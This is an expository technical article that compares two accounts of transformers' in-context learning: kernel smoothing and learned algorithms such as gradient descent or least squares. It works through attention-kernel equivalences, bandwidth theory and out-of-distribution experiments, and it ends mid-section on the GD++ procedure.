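# Whether transformers behave as kernel smoothers or as learned algorithms out of distribution

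## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no retraining, and researchers disagree about how it does so. Suppose the prompt gives the number pairs 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and 4→9, and the model has to predict the output for 50. A kernel smoother averages the outputs in the prompt, giving most weight to those whose inputs are closest to the new one, so it would predict at most 9. An algorithm that fits a straight line to the pairs would predict 101.

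If the input were 2.5 instead of 50, the kernel smoother and the learned algorithm would give similar answers. Good performance near the examples is therefore weak evidence about which one a model resembles. The interesting cases are out of distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data.

One account holds that transformers are, in effect, smoothers, and the other that they run a learned algorithm, meaning a procedure acquired in training that computes the answer from the examples by a rule valid beyond the training distribution. The usual candidates are least squares, which fits a linear rule by minimising squared error, and gradient descent, which approaches such a fit through repeated small corrections. The question matters for AI safety because the two accounts suggest different guesses about how a model's behaviour carries over to situations its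 training never covered. A model that runs a learned algorithm might even be a mesa-optimiser, which searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective.

### What a transformer computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. It then adds information about the token's position. The remaining computation is arithmetic on this sequence of vectors. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, reduces it to a repeating unit of attention followed by a small feed-forward network, which outputs a sequence as long as its input.

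Attention replaces a position's vector with a weighted average of vectors from positions in the sequence (in a language model, the position itself and the earlier ones). The weights are positive, sum to one, and grow with a learned measure of similarity. A layer usually computes several of these averages in parallel, each with its own measure of similarity. Each one is called a head, and the layer combines their results linearly. The feed-forward network then multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes every position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

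In the attention formula in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023), the output is the input plus the averaged term, so the old vector is kept rather than replaced. The resulting running sum is called the residual stream, a description that draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. A head late in the network therefore averages vectors that earlier layers have changed, and these may not resemble the raw contents of the prompt.

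The network also rescales its vectors along the way. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines layer normalisation as subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSnorm, a variant that needs less computation, leaves out the mean and the offset. In both versions, doubling every entry of a vector leaves the result unchanged, which matters when inputs are much larger than those in training. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

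### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*, which a language model such as GPT-3 can complete with *dog*. The worked examples are the context, and the new input, here *chien*, is the query. Some researchers use the term more broadly for any improvement in predictions as the prompt gets longer, but the dispute over smoothers and algorithms mostly concerns the narrow sense.

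Translation makes it hard to test whether a transformer can learn a new task from its prompt. A model trained on a large part of the web has already seen plenty of French, so the prompt may do little more than trigger a skill the model already had. The test needs tasks that the model did not learn in training.

Garg and colleagues therefore used numbers instead of text. For each training prompt, they drew a list of 20 weights, w, and a series of inputs, x, each with 20 entries. Every weight and entry came from a standard normal distribution. The output for each input was y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Each prompt alternates inputs and outputs: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Because w is redrawn for every prompt, there is no single function for the network to store.

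The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with about 9.5 million parameters, trained from random weights. At every input in the prompt, it predicted the output from the pairs before it, and training reduced the squared error averaged over all those positions. One model therefore learned to predict after any number of examples from zero to forty. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts, each with a different function, for a total of 32 million functions. To speed up training, the team started with 11 pairs per prompt and five non-zero input coordinates, then raised both numbers in stages.

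Least squares is the standard of comparison. The data have no noise, so 20 examples are enough to determine the 20 unknown weights, and from then on least squares makes no error. With fewer examples, it picks the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data. Garg and colleagues also scored a nearest-neighbour rule, which averages the outputs of the three closest examples and so is closely related to a smoother, and a crude estimator that estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ.

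The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Its error stayed close to that of least squares throughout, while the two simpler methods did far worse. Nearest neighbours does poorly here because, in 20 dimensions, even the closest of forty random inputs is not very close to the query.

Garg and colleagues make a good argument that the network does not simply store the functions it met in training and look up the best match. They calculated that the best of all 32 million weight lists would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 different functions, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and its error stayed close to that of the original model. The results are weaker evidence about what the network does instead, since quite different procedures can be equally accurate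 on prompts of the familiar kind. Garg and colleagues left open whether large language models, which are not trained on this task alone, use their examples in the same way.

### What "out of distribution" can mean

Garg and colleagues tested transformers on prompts that differed from the training prompts in a range of ways, and found that performance depended on the type of change. Zhang and colleagues named the main types.

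An **input shift**, which Zhang and colleagues call a covariate shift, changes the inputs the model receives. They might be three times larger than in training, or vary in only half as many directions. A **task shift** changes the functions or rules the model must infer. The lines might be steeper than any in training, the outputs might be noisy, or the function might be a curve when training used only lines.

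In a **query shift**, the query is unlike the context that comes before it, such as 50 after 1, 2, 3 and 4. Whether this is also an input shift depends on the training data. If training prompts often contained numbers up to 100, it is not. A smoother over the examples in the prompt will predict poorly whenever the query lies far from those examples, however common such numbers were in training, but a predictor that works by resemblance to its training data could handle the same prompt if training had included others like it.

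Some tests change two things at once. In one of Garg and colleagues' experiments, every context input has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query's signs are random. This changes both the context inputs and their relation to the query, so it would be unclear which change caused a failure.

Finally, the input may be **longer** than anything in training. The linear test-bed's training prompts had at most 41 pairs, and the training objective does not determine what the network does with 400. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simplified one-layer transformer and bound its error with one term that shrinks as test prompts grow and another that shrinks only as training prompts grow. Even unlimited examples at test time therefore do not fully make up for short prompts in training.

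### What "the transformer is a kernel smoother" can mean

The claim that transformers behave as kernel smoothers can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not settle another. The model could be averaging over the tokens inside a single attention head, the examples in the prompt, or its training data.

For a single attention head, the kernel-smoothing claim is true almost by definition. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) states that once the head's matrices are fixed, its output is algebraically identical to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the standard kernel smoother that statisticians have used since 1964. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing this point first, in 2019.

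The main limit on this identity is that many recent models do not use standard attention in every layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several open-weight releases from 2026 that mix mechanisms. Qwen3.8, for instance, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Gated DeltaNet carries forward a running summary of fixed size instead of averaging over all earlier positions. Gemma 4 also mixes two kinds of layer, but both are attention, and most of its layers average only over a window of nearby positions.

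The bolder claim, about the prompt, is that the whole network predicts the query's output by averaging the context examples' outputs, weighted by their similarity to the query. This could turn out to be false, but it has some evidence. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarises the work of Han and colleagues as showing that in-context predictions approach kernel regression as the number of examples grows, and that attention weights alone were enough to reconstruct a language model's predictions with high accuracy.

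A stack of kernel smoothers need not be a kernel smoother, so the identity for single heads does not show that a whole transformer is one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attention as "a learned, data-dependent smoother" and then presents a theorem that a transformer, given a suitable encoding, can approximate ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), a nearest-neighbour rule or a few steps of gradient descent. The two statements are compatible because later heads average vectors that earlier layers have already processed, and the feed-forward layers between them transform those vectors nonlinearly. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

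The claim about training data goes back to Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is a looser thing than a smoother. It builds its prediction from similarities to all its training inputs, but the coefficients come from solving a fitting problem and need not be positive or sum to one. Domingos proved that a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps can be written as

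f(x) = b(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples and b is the model before training. The proof is short. Each training step nudges the parameters to reduce the error on the training examples. By the chain rule, the effect of that nudge on the prediction at x is a sum with one term per example. Each term multiplies how much the loss on that example would respond to a change in its prediction by the dot product of two gradients, one at x and one at xᵢ, where a gradient records how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. Adding these dot products up over the whole of training gives K.

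So two inputs are "similar" if the model's outputs on them depend on the parameters in a similar way, even if the inputs are far apart. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that the coefficients are hard to interpret because they change with x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, have since extended the result to Adam and other optimisers used in practice. Their version describes the model's expected output, with an error that shrinks with the step size.

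Domingos took the theorem to explain why deep networks can fail quickly as a query moves away from the training data, but the theorem also covers models that extrapolate well. He notes that for a linear model, K is just the dot product of the inputs. A straight line fitted by gradient descent to the four pairs at the start is therefore a kernel machine in his sense, and it still gives the right answer for 50. In experiments by Courtois and colleagues, networks extrapolated perfectly on the simplest problems and broke down on harder ones, such as recovering a shape from its boundary. Because the formula fits both the successes and the failures, distinguishing them requires further facts about K.

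Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give a clear example of a predictor that is a kernel method over its training prompts but not a kernel smoother over the examples within a prompt. They trained a plain kernel machine, with no attention and a fixed kernel, on a version of the linear test-bed, treating each entire prompt as one input. This predictor works from similarities to its training prompts by construction, yet with a moderate amount of training data its predictions came close to ridge regression on the examples inside the prompt. If the training tasks average to zero, the learned function at that stage is roughly proportional to Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where x is the query. The weight on an example turns negative when the example and the query point in opposite directions, and its magnitude grows as the query moves away from the origin, neither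 of which can happen in a smoother. The match with ridge regression is approximate and is worse for short prompts. With L examples in d dimensions, the theory predicts that the function at this stage captures a fraction L/(L+d+1) of the ridge solution.

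## Attention as a weighted average of examples

Nadaraya and Watson, working independently, defined the kernel smoother's prediction at a new input x as a weighted average of all n known outputs:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are and is never negative. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

An attention head does the same with vectors. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix W_Q to produce a query vector q. It multiplies each vector it can draw on by two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V, to produce a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its output is

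Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax is the step that turns the scores q·kᵢ/√d into positive weights with a sum of one, and standard attention is often called softmax attention for that reason. The two formulas match term by term:

| Kernel smoother | Attention head |
|---|---|
| New input x | Query vector q |
| Known inputs xᵢ | Keys kᵢ |
| Known outputs yᵢ | Values vᵢ |
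| Kernel K(x, xᵢ) | exp(q·kᵢ/√d) |

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai et al., 2019), the first paper to publish this match between attention and kernel smoothing, also tested replacing the exponential kernel with others. Training failed to converge with a linear kernel, but symmetric kernels worked about as well as the usual asymmetric ones.

Shalizi, a statistician, noticed for himself in 2023 that attention matches kernel smoothing. After reading the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer several times, he could follow the mathematics but did not see what attention was supposed to do. He dislikes the name, because human attention is selective and softmax attention gives some weight to every available vector. He thinks the identity "takes nothing away from the incredibly impressive engineering accomplishment" of language models, and points out that a large and able group of researchers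 worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything similar. This also suggests that averaging by similarity is not the whole explanation for the models' success, since the older smoothers should otherwise have done better.

### How exact the match is

Textbook smoothers often use a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two inputs. The attention kernel is close to one. Writing ‖k‖ for the length of a vector k, we have 2q·k = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖², and so

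exp(q·k/√d) = exp(−‖q − k‖²/(2√d)) × exp(‖q‖²/(2√d)) × exp(‖k‖²/(2√d))

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel. The second is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the sum. The third cancels only if all the keys have the same length. Some networks rescale their queries and keys to a common length, and *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin et al., 2025) notes that softmax attention is then exactly a Gaussian kernel smoother. Otherwise, longer keys get extra weight regardless of their distance from the query.

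*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) equates the bandwidth of this Gaussian with the square root of the softmax temperature, which is the number that divides the scores (here √d). A larger d therefore widens the kernel if the vectors have a fixed length. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* instead gives the bandwidth as 1/√d and concludes the opposite. In practice, training affects the kernel's width more than d does, since larger entries in W_Q or W_K spread the scores out and concentrate the weights on fewer keys.

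The identity takes the head's matrices and input vectors as given and doesn't explain where they come from. An ordinary smoother measures similarity only by the distance between inputs. Attention also uses the outputs to learn its measure, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out, so it can learn to ignore an input feature that is irrelevant to the answer. The learned similarity also need not be symmetric, because W_Q and W_K are separate matrices. For example, a pronoun can put most of its weight on the noun it refers to without the noun putting most of its weight on the pronoun. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that this type of attention can learn any asymmetric kernel, including kernels outside the standard theory of kernel machines.

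Given the number pairs 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and 4→9, an ordinary kernel smoother takes a weighted average of the outputs 3, 5, 7 and 9. An attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors that W_V computes from its inputs, and these need not represent the outputs in the prompt.

*Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) shows that an attention layer can be an exact Gaussian kernel smoother and still closely approximate an algorithm, the Kalman filter. A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity, such as the position of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. Each time a measurement arrives, it updates its last estimate by a fixed linear rule. Goel and Bartlett constructed a transformer with one attention layer that follows the filter as closely as desired. The layer's values are the results of applying the update rule to each recent pair of estimate and measurement,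 and its kernel is so narrow that almost all the weight goes to the latest result. To get an exact Gaussian without rescaling the vectors, they include the products of pairs of coordinates in each input. They chose the weights by hand, so the construction doesn't show what training would find.

Later attention heads work on vectors that earlier layers have already transformed, so a late head may be averaging the intermediate results of a long calculation.

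### An average stays within the range of its values

Since a head's weights are positive and sum to one, its output lies between the smallest and largest values. When the values are vectors, the output lies in their convex hull, the smallest region that contains them all and every line segment between two of its points. This is true for any kernel and bandwidth.

A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1, so that K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2), gives these predictions for the four number pairs:

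| New input | Smoother's prediction | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 4 | 7.96 | 9 |
| 50 | 9.00 | 101 |

The prediction at 2.5 is correct because the examples on either side balance. The prediction at 4 is too low, even though the prompt contains the pair 4→9, because all the other examples have smaller inputs and pull the average down. At 50, the example at 4 outweighs the one at 3 by a factor of e^46.5, so the prediction is almost exactly 9 and hardly changes for larger inputs.

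The error at 4 is what statisticians call boundary bias. Zuo and colleagues expect it to be worse in high dimensions and common when a model predicts one token after another. Statisticians usually correct it by fitting a straight line to the examples, with more weight on those near the query, instead of taking a weighted average. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the outputs, but some weights can be negative, so it can fall outside their convex hull. The four pairs lie exactly on a line, so this fit predicts 101 at 50. Zuo and colleagues build the fit into a new type of attention that standard transformers do not have.

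A standard attention layer can also produce outputs outside the convex hull, because its linear combination of the heads' averages can subtract one from another. Suppose one head puts nearly all its weight on the pair 4→9, giving 9, and another weights all four pairs equally, giving 6. Twice the first minus the second is 12, which is larger than any output in the prompt and is the correct answer for an input of 5.5. But the layer's coefficients are fixed after training, and with these two the result can never exceed 2 × 9 − 3 = 15, whatever the attention weights, which is still far from 101. So a single head cannot leave the hull, and a layer of heads can leave it only by a limited amount. A whole transformer has no such limit, because its later layers can multiply and rescale what the heads produce.

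### How training sets the bandwidth

A smoother's bandwidth, h, determines how far from the query its average reaches. Suppose the function changes by at most L per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), the outputs contain noise of variance σ², and the inputs have d dimensions. Examples within a distance h of the query have true outputs within Lh of the right answer, so averaging them produces a systematic error, or bias, of at most Lh. Roughly nhᵈ of the n examples lie that close, and averaging over them reduces the variance from noise to about σ²/(nhᵈ). The expected squared error is then at most about

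L²h² + σ²/(nhᵈ)

A wider window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when h is proportional to (σ²/(nL²))^(1/(d+2)). The best window is therefore narrow when the function is steep or examples are plentiful, and wide when the outputs are noisy.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, asked what bandwidth a single softmax attention head learns. They set the values equal to the noisy outputs in the prompt and let training choose only M, the product of the key and query matrices. The prediction is then

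Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢᵀMx) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀMx)

The head trains on many regression tasks that share only their noise level and a limit on how steep their functions can be. In the simplest case the inputs lie on a sphere, where a larger dot product means a smaller distance. Collins and colleagues proved that the best M in this case is a fixed matrix multiplied by a single number w. A larger w narrows the window, and w grows as some power of nL²/σ², the ratio from the calculation above. Training the head therefore amounts to choosing a bandwidth that suits the training tasks. The best head weights all the examples equally if every training function is constant, and it should attend only to the nearest example if the functions change very rapidly.

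Their simulations with five-dimensional inputs agreed. The learned M was larger after training on steeper functions or longer prompts, and it grew more slowly with more noise. A head can also learn different widths in different directions. When the training functions depended on only two of ten input dimensions, softmax attention learned to ignore the other eight, but linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, did not. Linear attention has no window to adjust, since multiplying M by a constant scales all its weights equally.

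According to Collins and colleagues, the head adapts only to how fast the functions vary. They trained separate heads on straight lines, bent lines and cosine waves with the same maximum steepness, then tested each head on all three families. The errors were similar for every pairing. But when tested on cosine waves, heads trained on cosine waves ten times flatter or ten times steeper did much worse than heads trained on straight lines of the right steepness.

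This predicts that if the test functions vary faster than the training functions, the window will be too wide and the head will average in outputs that are far from the right answer. Collins and colleagues proved that, for the bent-line family, the squared error is then at least proportional to the square of the steepness of the test functions. If the test functions vary more slowly, the window is too narrow and the head averages out less noise than it could. Because M does not change after training, a prompt full of steep examples does not narrow the window.

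The theory covers only one layer, because in a deeper network the vectors that each head compares change from layer to layer. A deep transformer could in principle use its early layers to estimate the steepness from the prompt, then lengthen the query vector to narrow the window. The prediction therefore applies to a smoother with a fixed bandwidth, and a transformer that did not follow it might still be a smoother with an adjustable bandwidth.

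### What more examples can fix

A longer prompt alone does not correct a window that is too wide. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) studies transformers that train on many small simulated data sets and then predict labels for a new data set in a single pass. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on data sets of up to 1,023 examples, but its predictions keep improving when it receives more than that. Nagler explains the improvement by treating variance and bias separately.

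The variance of a one-layer transformer's prediction shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows, whatever the network has learned. If the inputs and the network's weights are bounded, the attention scores all lie between −c and c for some c, so no example can have a weight above e^(2c)/n. Replacing one example therefore changes the prediction by an amount of order 1/n. A standard result on functions of this kind implies that random fluctuations in the prediction are of order 1/√n, so the variance falls as 1/n.

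Nagler proved that a predictor can converge to the truth for a rich class of functions only if it becomes local, relying on examples ever closer to the query as their number grows. Almost any change to the labels of distant examples would then leave the prediction unaffected. A fixed attention head cannot become local in this way because its scores are bounded below as well as above, so distant examples keep a share of the total weight no matter how many close ones the prompt contains. As examples are added, its prediction converges to a smoothed version of the true function, which leaves a bias. The network's prediction may still be close to the truth if its other parts combine the outputs of several heads well, but the remaining error is not guaranteed to go to zero.

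Nagler checked this on TabPFN with 500 simulated data sets, in which the probability of a label followed a sine wave over five-dimensional inputs. The variance fell as 1/n. The bias fell up to about 1,000 examples and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the examples closest to each query, never more than 500, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher. This is good evidence that the bias had levelled off because the network's predictions were not local enough. The plateau is harder to attribute to the architecture alone, since it appeared at about the largest data set size used in TabPFN's training.

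Later theorems show that transformers can avoid the plateau if the network changes with the number of examples, n. Their standard is the minimax rate, the fastest fall in error that any method can guarantee for every function of a given smoothness. For functions of smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) in d dimensions, the squared error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)). *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer implementing a kernel smoother can reach this rate up to logarithmic factors, but only for α up to 1. Local averages make poor use of greater smoothness because they approximate the function near the query by a constant.

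Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, removed that restriction. Their transformer works in three stages:

1. The first three blocks compute each example's position relative to the query and a kernel weight that falls to zero at a distance set by the bandwidth.
2. Further blocks compute powers and products of those relative positions, which are the terms of a polynomial, and multiply them and the outputs by the square roots of the kernel weights.
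3. The remaining blocks take a number of gradient descent steps proportional to log n towards the polynomial that best fits the weighted examples. The polynomial's value at the query is the prediction.

The bandwidth in this construction shrinks as n^(−1/(2α+d)), and the network gets deeper and may use larger weights as n grows. These changes let it avoid the limit on Nagler's fixed network. The number of parameters it needs is proportional to log n, far fewer than in earlier constructions such as that of Shen and colleagues, which needed a number proportional to n.

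This construction combines smoothing with a learned algorithm, so a transformer need not be only one or the other. It uses similarity to determine which examples count and gradient descent to predict from them, rather than fitting one rule to the whole prompt. The theorem does not show that training finds this mechanism. It covers any network in the class whose training error is close enough to the minimum, and Ching and colleagues do not analyse whether ordinary training reaches that level. In their simulation, which used prompts of only 15 to 35 examples, a trained 12-block transformer's error fell with the number of examples much as a local cubic fit's did, and was lower throughout. In both the theorem and the simulation, queries come from the same distribution as the examples, so neither shows what happens far from the data.

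### Attention weights in trained networks

Shen and colleagues tested whether training a transformer produces a kernel smoother. They first proved that a transformer can be one. In their five-layer construction, the early layers compute the squared distance from the query to each example, and the last layer uses those distances as attention scores to average the examples' outputs. The result exactly equals the Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

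They then trained transformers on 50,000 regression tasks. The inputs were random points on an ordinary sphere, and each function was a random combination of ten spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. For each of 5,000 new prompts, they computed the correlation between the query's last-layer attention scores for the examples and a Gaussian kernel of the distance from the query to each example.

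| Examples in the prompt | Mean correlation (± standard deviation) | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 ± 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 ± 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 ± 0.19 | 0.03 |

These correlations are substantial, but the evidence is weaker than the first row suggests. A high correlation among four points easily arises by chance, which is why the p-value there is the highest of the four. With 32 examples, a correlation of 0.67 means the Gaussian kernel accounts for a little under half of the variation in the scores. Shen and colleagues also left negative correlations out of their histograms. These made up about 8% of the prompts with four or eight examples and 5% of those with 16. The averages may leave them out too, because if 8% of the correlations for four examples were negative, a mean of 0.86 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.26, and the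 reported one is 0.21.

A similar plot for one GPT-2 head adds little, because Shen and colleagues sorted the scores from highest to lowest, and any list sorted that way gives a falling curve.

The main experiment shows that trained networks tend to give nearby examples more weight on this task, as a smoother would. It is less informative about the networks' predictions. Many other kernels also fall with distance and would correlate with a Gaussian. Earlier layers can also change the vectors that the last layer averages, so a network could weight its examples in a roughly Gaussian pattern and still predict something other than an average of the outputs in the prompt.

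## In-context learning as gradient descent or least squares

In 2022 and 2023, several teams proposed that transformers use gradient descent to fit a rule to the examples in a prompt. This can mean that weights implementing the procedure exist, that training finds them, or that large language models trained on ordinary text also use the procedure. The evidence for each claim is much weaker than for the one before it.

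### One attention layer as one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand a set of weights that implements gradient descent. Each token holds a whole example, with the input xᵢ and the output yᵢ side by side, and the query's token holds x and a zero. The attention is linear, meaning it has no softmax, so a head multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results.

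Suppose the rule to be fitted is y = w·x. The squared error over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent from w₀, with learning rate η, changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ) xᵢ

and so changes the prediction at any input x by

Δw·x = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

This is a sum over the examples in which each term contains a dot product between two inputs, and a linear attention head computes sums of exactly that form. To get this one, let W_K and W_Q keep x and discard y, so that the scores are xᵢ·x. Let W_V put the error w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ in the slot for the output and zeros everywhere else, and multiply the result by η/N. The head then subtracts Δw·xⱼ from the output slot of every token j:

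yⱼ ← yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ

If w₀ is zero, each example's slot now holds the part of its output that the new rule fails to explain. The query's slot started at zero, so it holds minus the prediction, and a change of sign at the end gives

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A second layer of the same kind fits the residuals from the first, so K layers perform K gradient steps. The network updates the data at each step without explicitly storing w.

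The one-step prediction is the same, apart from the step size, as the crude estimator that did badly in Garg and colleagues' comparison. It is also roughly the function that Turnbull and Simon's kernel machine learned without attention. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single layer of this type can also be described as kernel smoothing, although its weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

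The pairs 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and 4→9 show how it differs from an ordinary smoother. The table includes a second input, fixed at 1, so that the fitted line can have an intercept.

| Procedure | Prediction at 2.5 | Prediction at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoother, bandwidth 1 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| One gradient step from zero | 5.96 | 105.5 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 5.80 | 100.8 |
| Least squares | 6.00 | 101 |

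The gradient step in the table uses the step size that reduces the error most on this prompt. A trained layer has to use one step size for every prompt, so it could do much worse here. Still, all three fitting procedures extrapolate, so a prediction near 100 would be weak evidence of which one a model uses.

### What training finds in a single layer

To test whether training arrives at these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts of ten examples, with ten-dimensional inputs and a new noiseless linear rule for each prompt. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks. The layer and the gradient step had the same error. On 10,000 new tasks, their predictions were also nearly identical and changed with the query in nearly the same way.

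Different computations can produce the same predictions, so the team also compared the weights. They first corrected for scale, because doubling a linear layer's value weights and halving its score weights doesn't change its output. After this correction, the trained matrices looked like the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either.

They then applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output, although training had used it only once. The repeated layer diverged, and so did gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. When they shrank every update to 75% of its size, both errors fell steadily and by the same amount over 50 repetitions.

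*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that if the inputs, the weights w and the noise are all normally distributed, the single layer of linear attention with the lowest possible training error takes exactly one gradient descent step from w = 0. The proof rewrites the training error as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied w and the ridge regression solution. The layer would therefore do best by matching that solution, but this requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. A single layer of linear attention can only multiply its inputs and add up the products, so one gradient step is the closest it can get. The result is about as good as evidence for a learned procedure gets, though such a simple layer has few alternatives.

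Mahankali and colleagues also showed that the best layer still takes one gradient step towards a linear fit for some outputs that are not linear in the inputs, such as those of a neural network with random weights. In this case, the procedure reflects the limits of the layer more than the task.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a similar result for noiseless tasks in which the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then makes a preconditioned step, which here means one with a separate step size for each direction. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction i and n is the number of examples, that step size is

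1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

Directions with large variance get small steps. The second term makes all the steps smaller when there are few examples, much as a ridge penalty would. The step sizes are part of the trained weights, so they suit the variances in the training data and do not adjust to a prompt with different variances.

When all d variances equal 1, the step size is n/(n+d+1), and the error left after one gradient step is (d+1)/(n+d+1), scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. In Garg and colleagues' setup, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, this error is 0.34. Their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006, so it must be doing far more than one step.

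Both theorems describe the minimum of the training error, which training might not reach. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the single linear layer, gradient-based training converges to this minimum in the limit of very small steps.

### What softmax and the other standard parts change

Standard transformers use softmax attention, and von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match the error of a gradient step. Their plausible explanation is that exp(s) is roughly 1 + s for a small score s. The s gives the linear term that gradient descent needs, but the 1 adds an equal share of every example's output. A second head can subtract that share. In a trained layer with two heads, unwanted terms in the two score matrices almost cancelled, and the error came much closer to that of a gradient step but did not quite reach it. Layer normalisation also made the match worse.

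Language models also differ in that they do not receive each input and its output in one token. When the team put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model seems to have learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. This model took about ten times as long to train, and the team could not train it without softmax in the first layer.

Feed-forward layers allow the network to fit curves. If a feed-forward layer transforms each input x into m(x) before the attention layer, the gradient step fits a rule that is linear in m(x) but can be highly non-linear in x. On sine waves, a trained model of this kind behaved almost identically to a feed-forward network trained so that one gradient step on its last layer would work well.

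For classification, softmax turns out to be exactly what gradient descent needs. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of +1 and −1 and define zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that a rule θ classifies example i correctly whenever θ·zᵢ is positive. They use the exponential loss, Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ). A gradient descent step, divided by the loss itself, then moves θ in the direction

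Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

This is a softmax average of the zᵢ, with the most weight on the examples that θ currently fits worst. An ordinary attention head can compute it exactly if its query is built from θ. Zhang and Cao also proved that training gives a single layer weights of this type. However, their training target was the result of a gradient step, so they trained the layer to carry out this procedure instead of leaving it to learn one.

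### Faster procedures in deeper networks

K layers of linear attention can make K gradient steps, but von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks generally do better than that. A variant of gradient descent that they named GD++ describes the trained models well. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs:

x ← x − γXXᵀx

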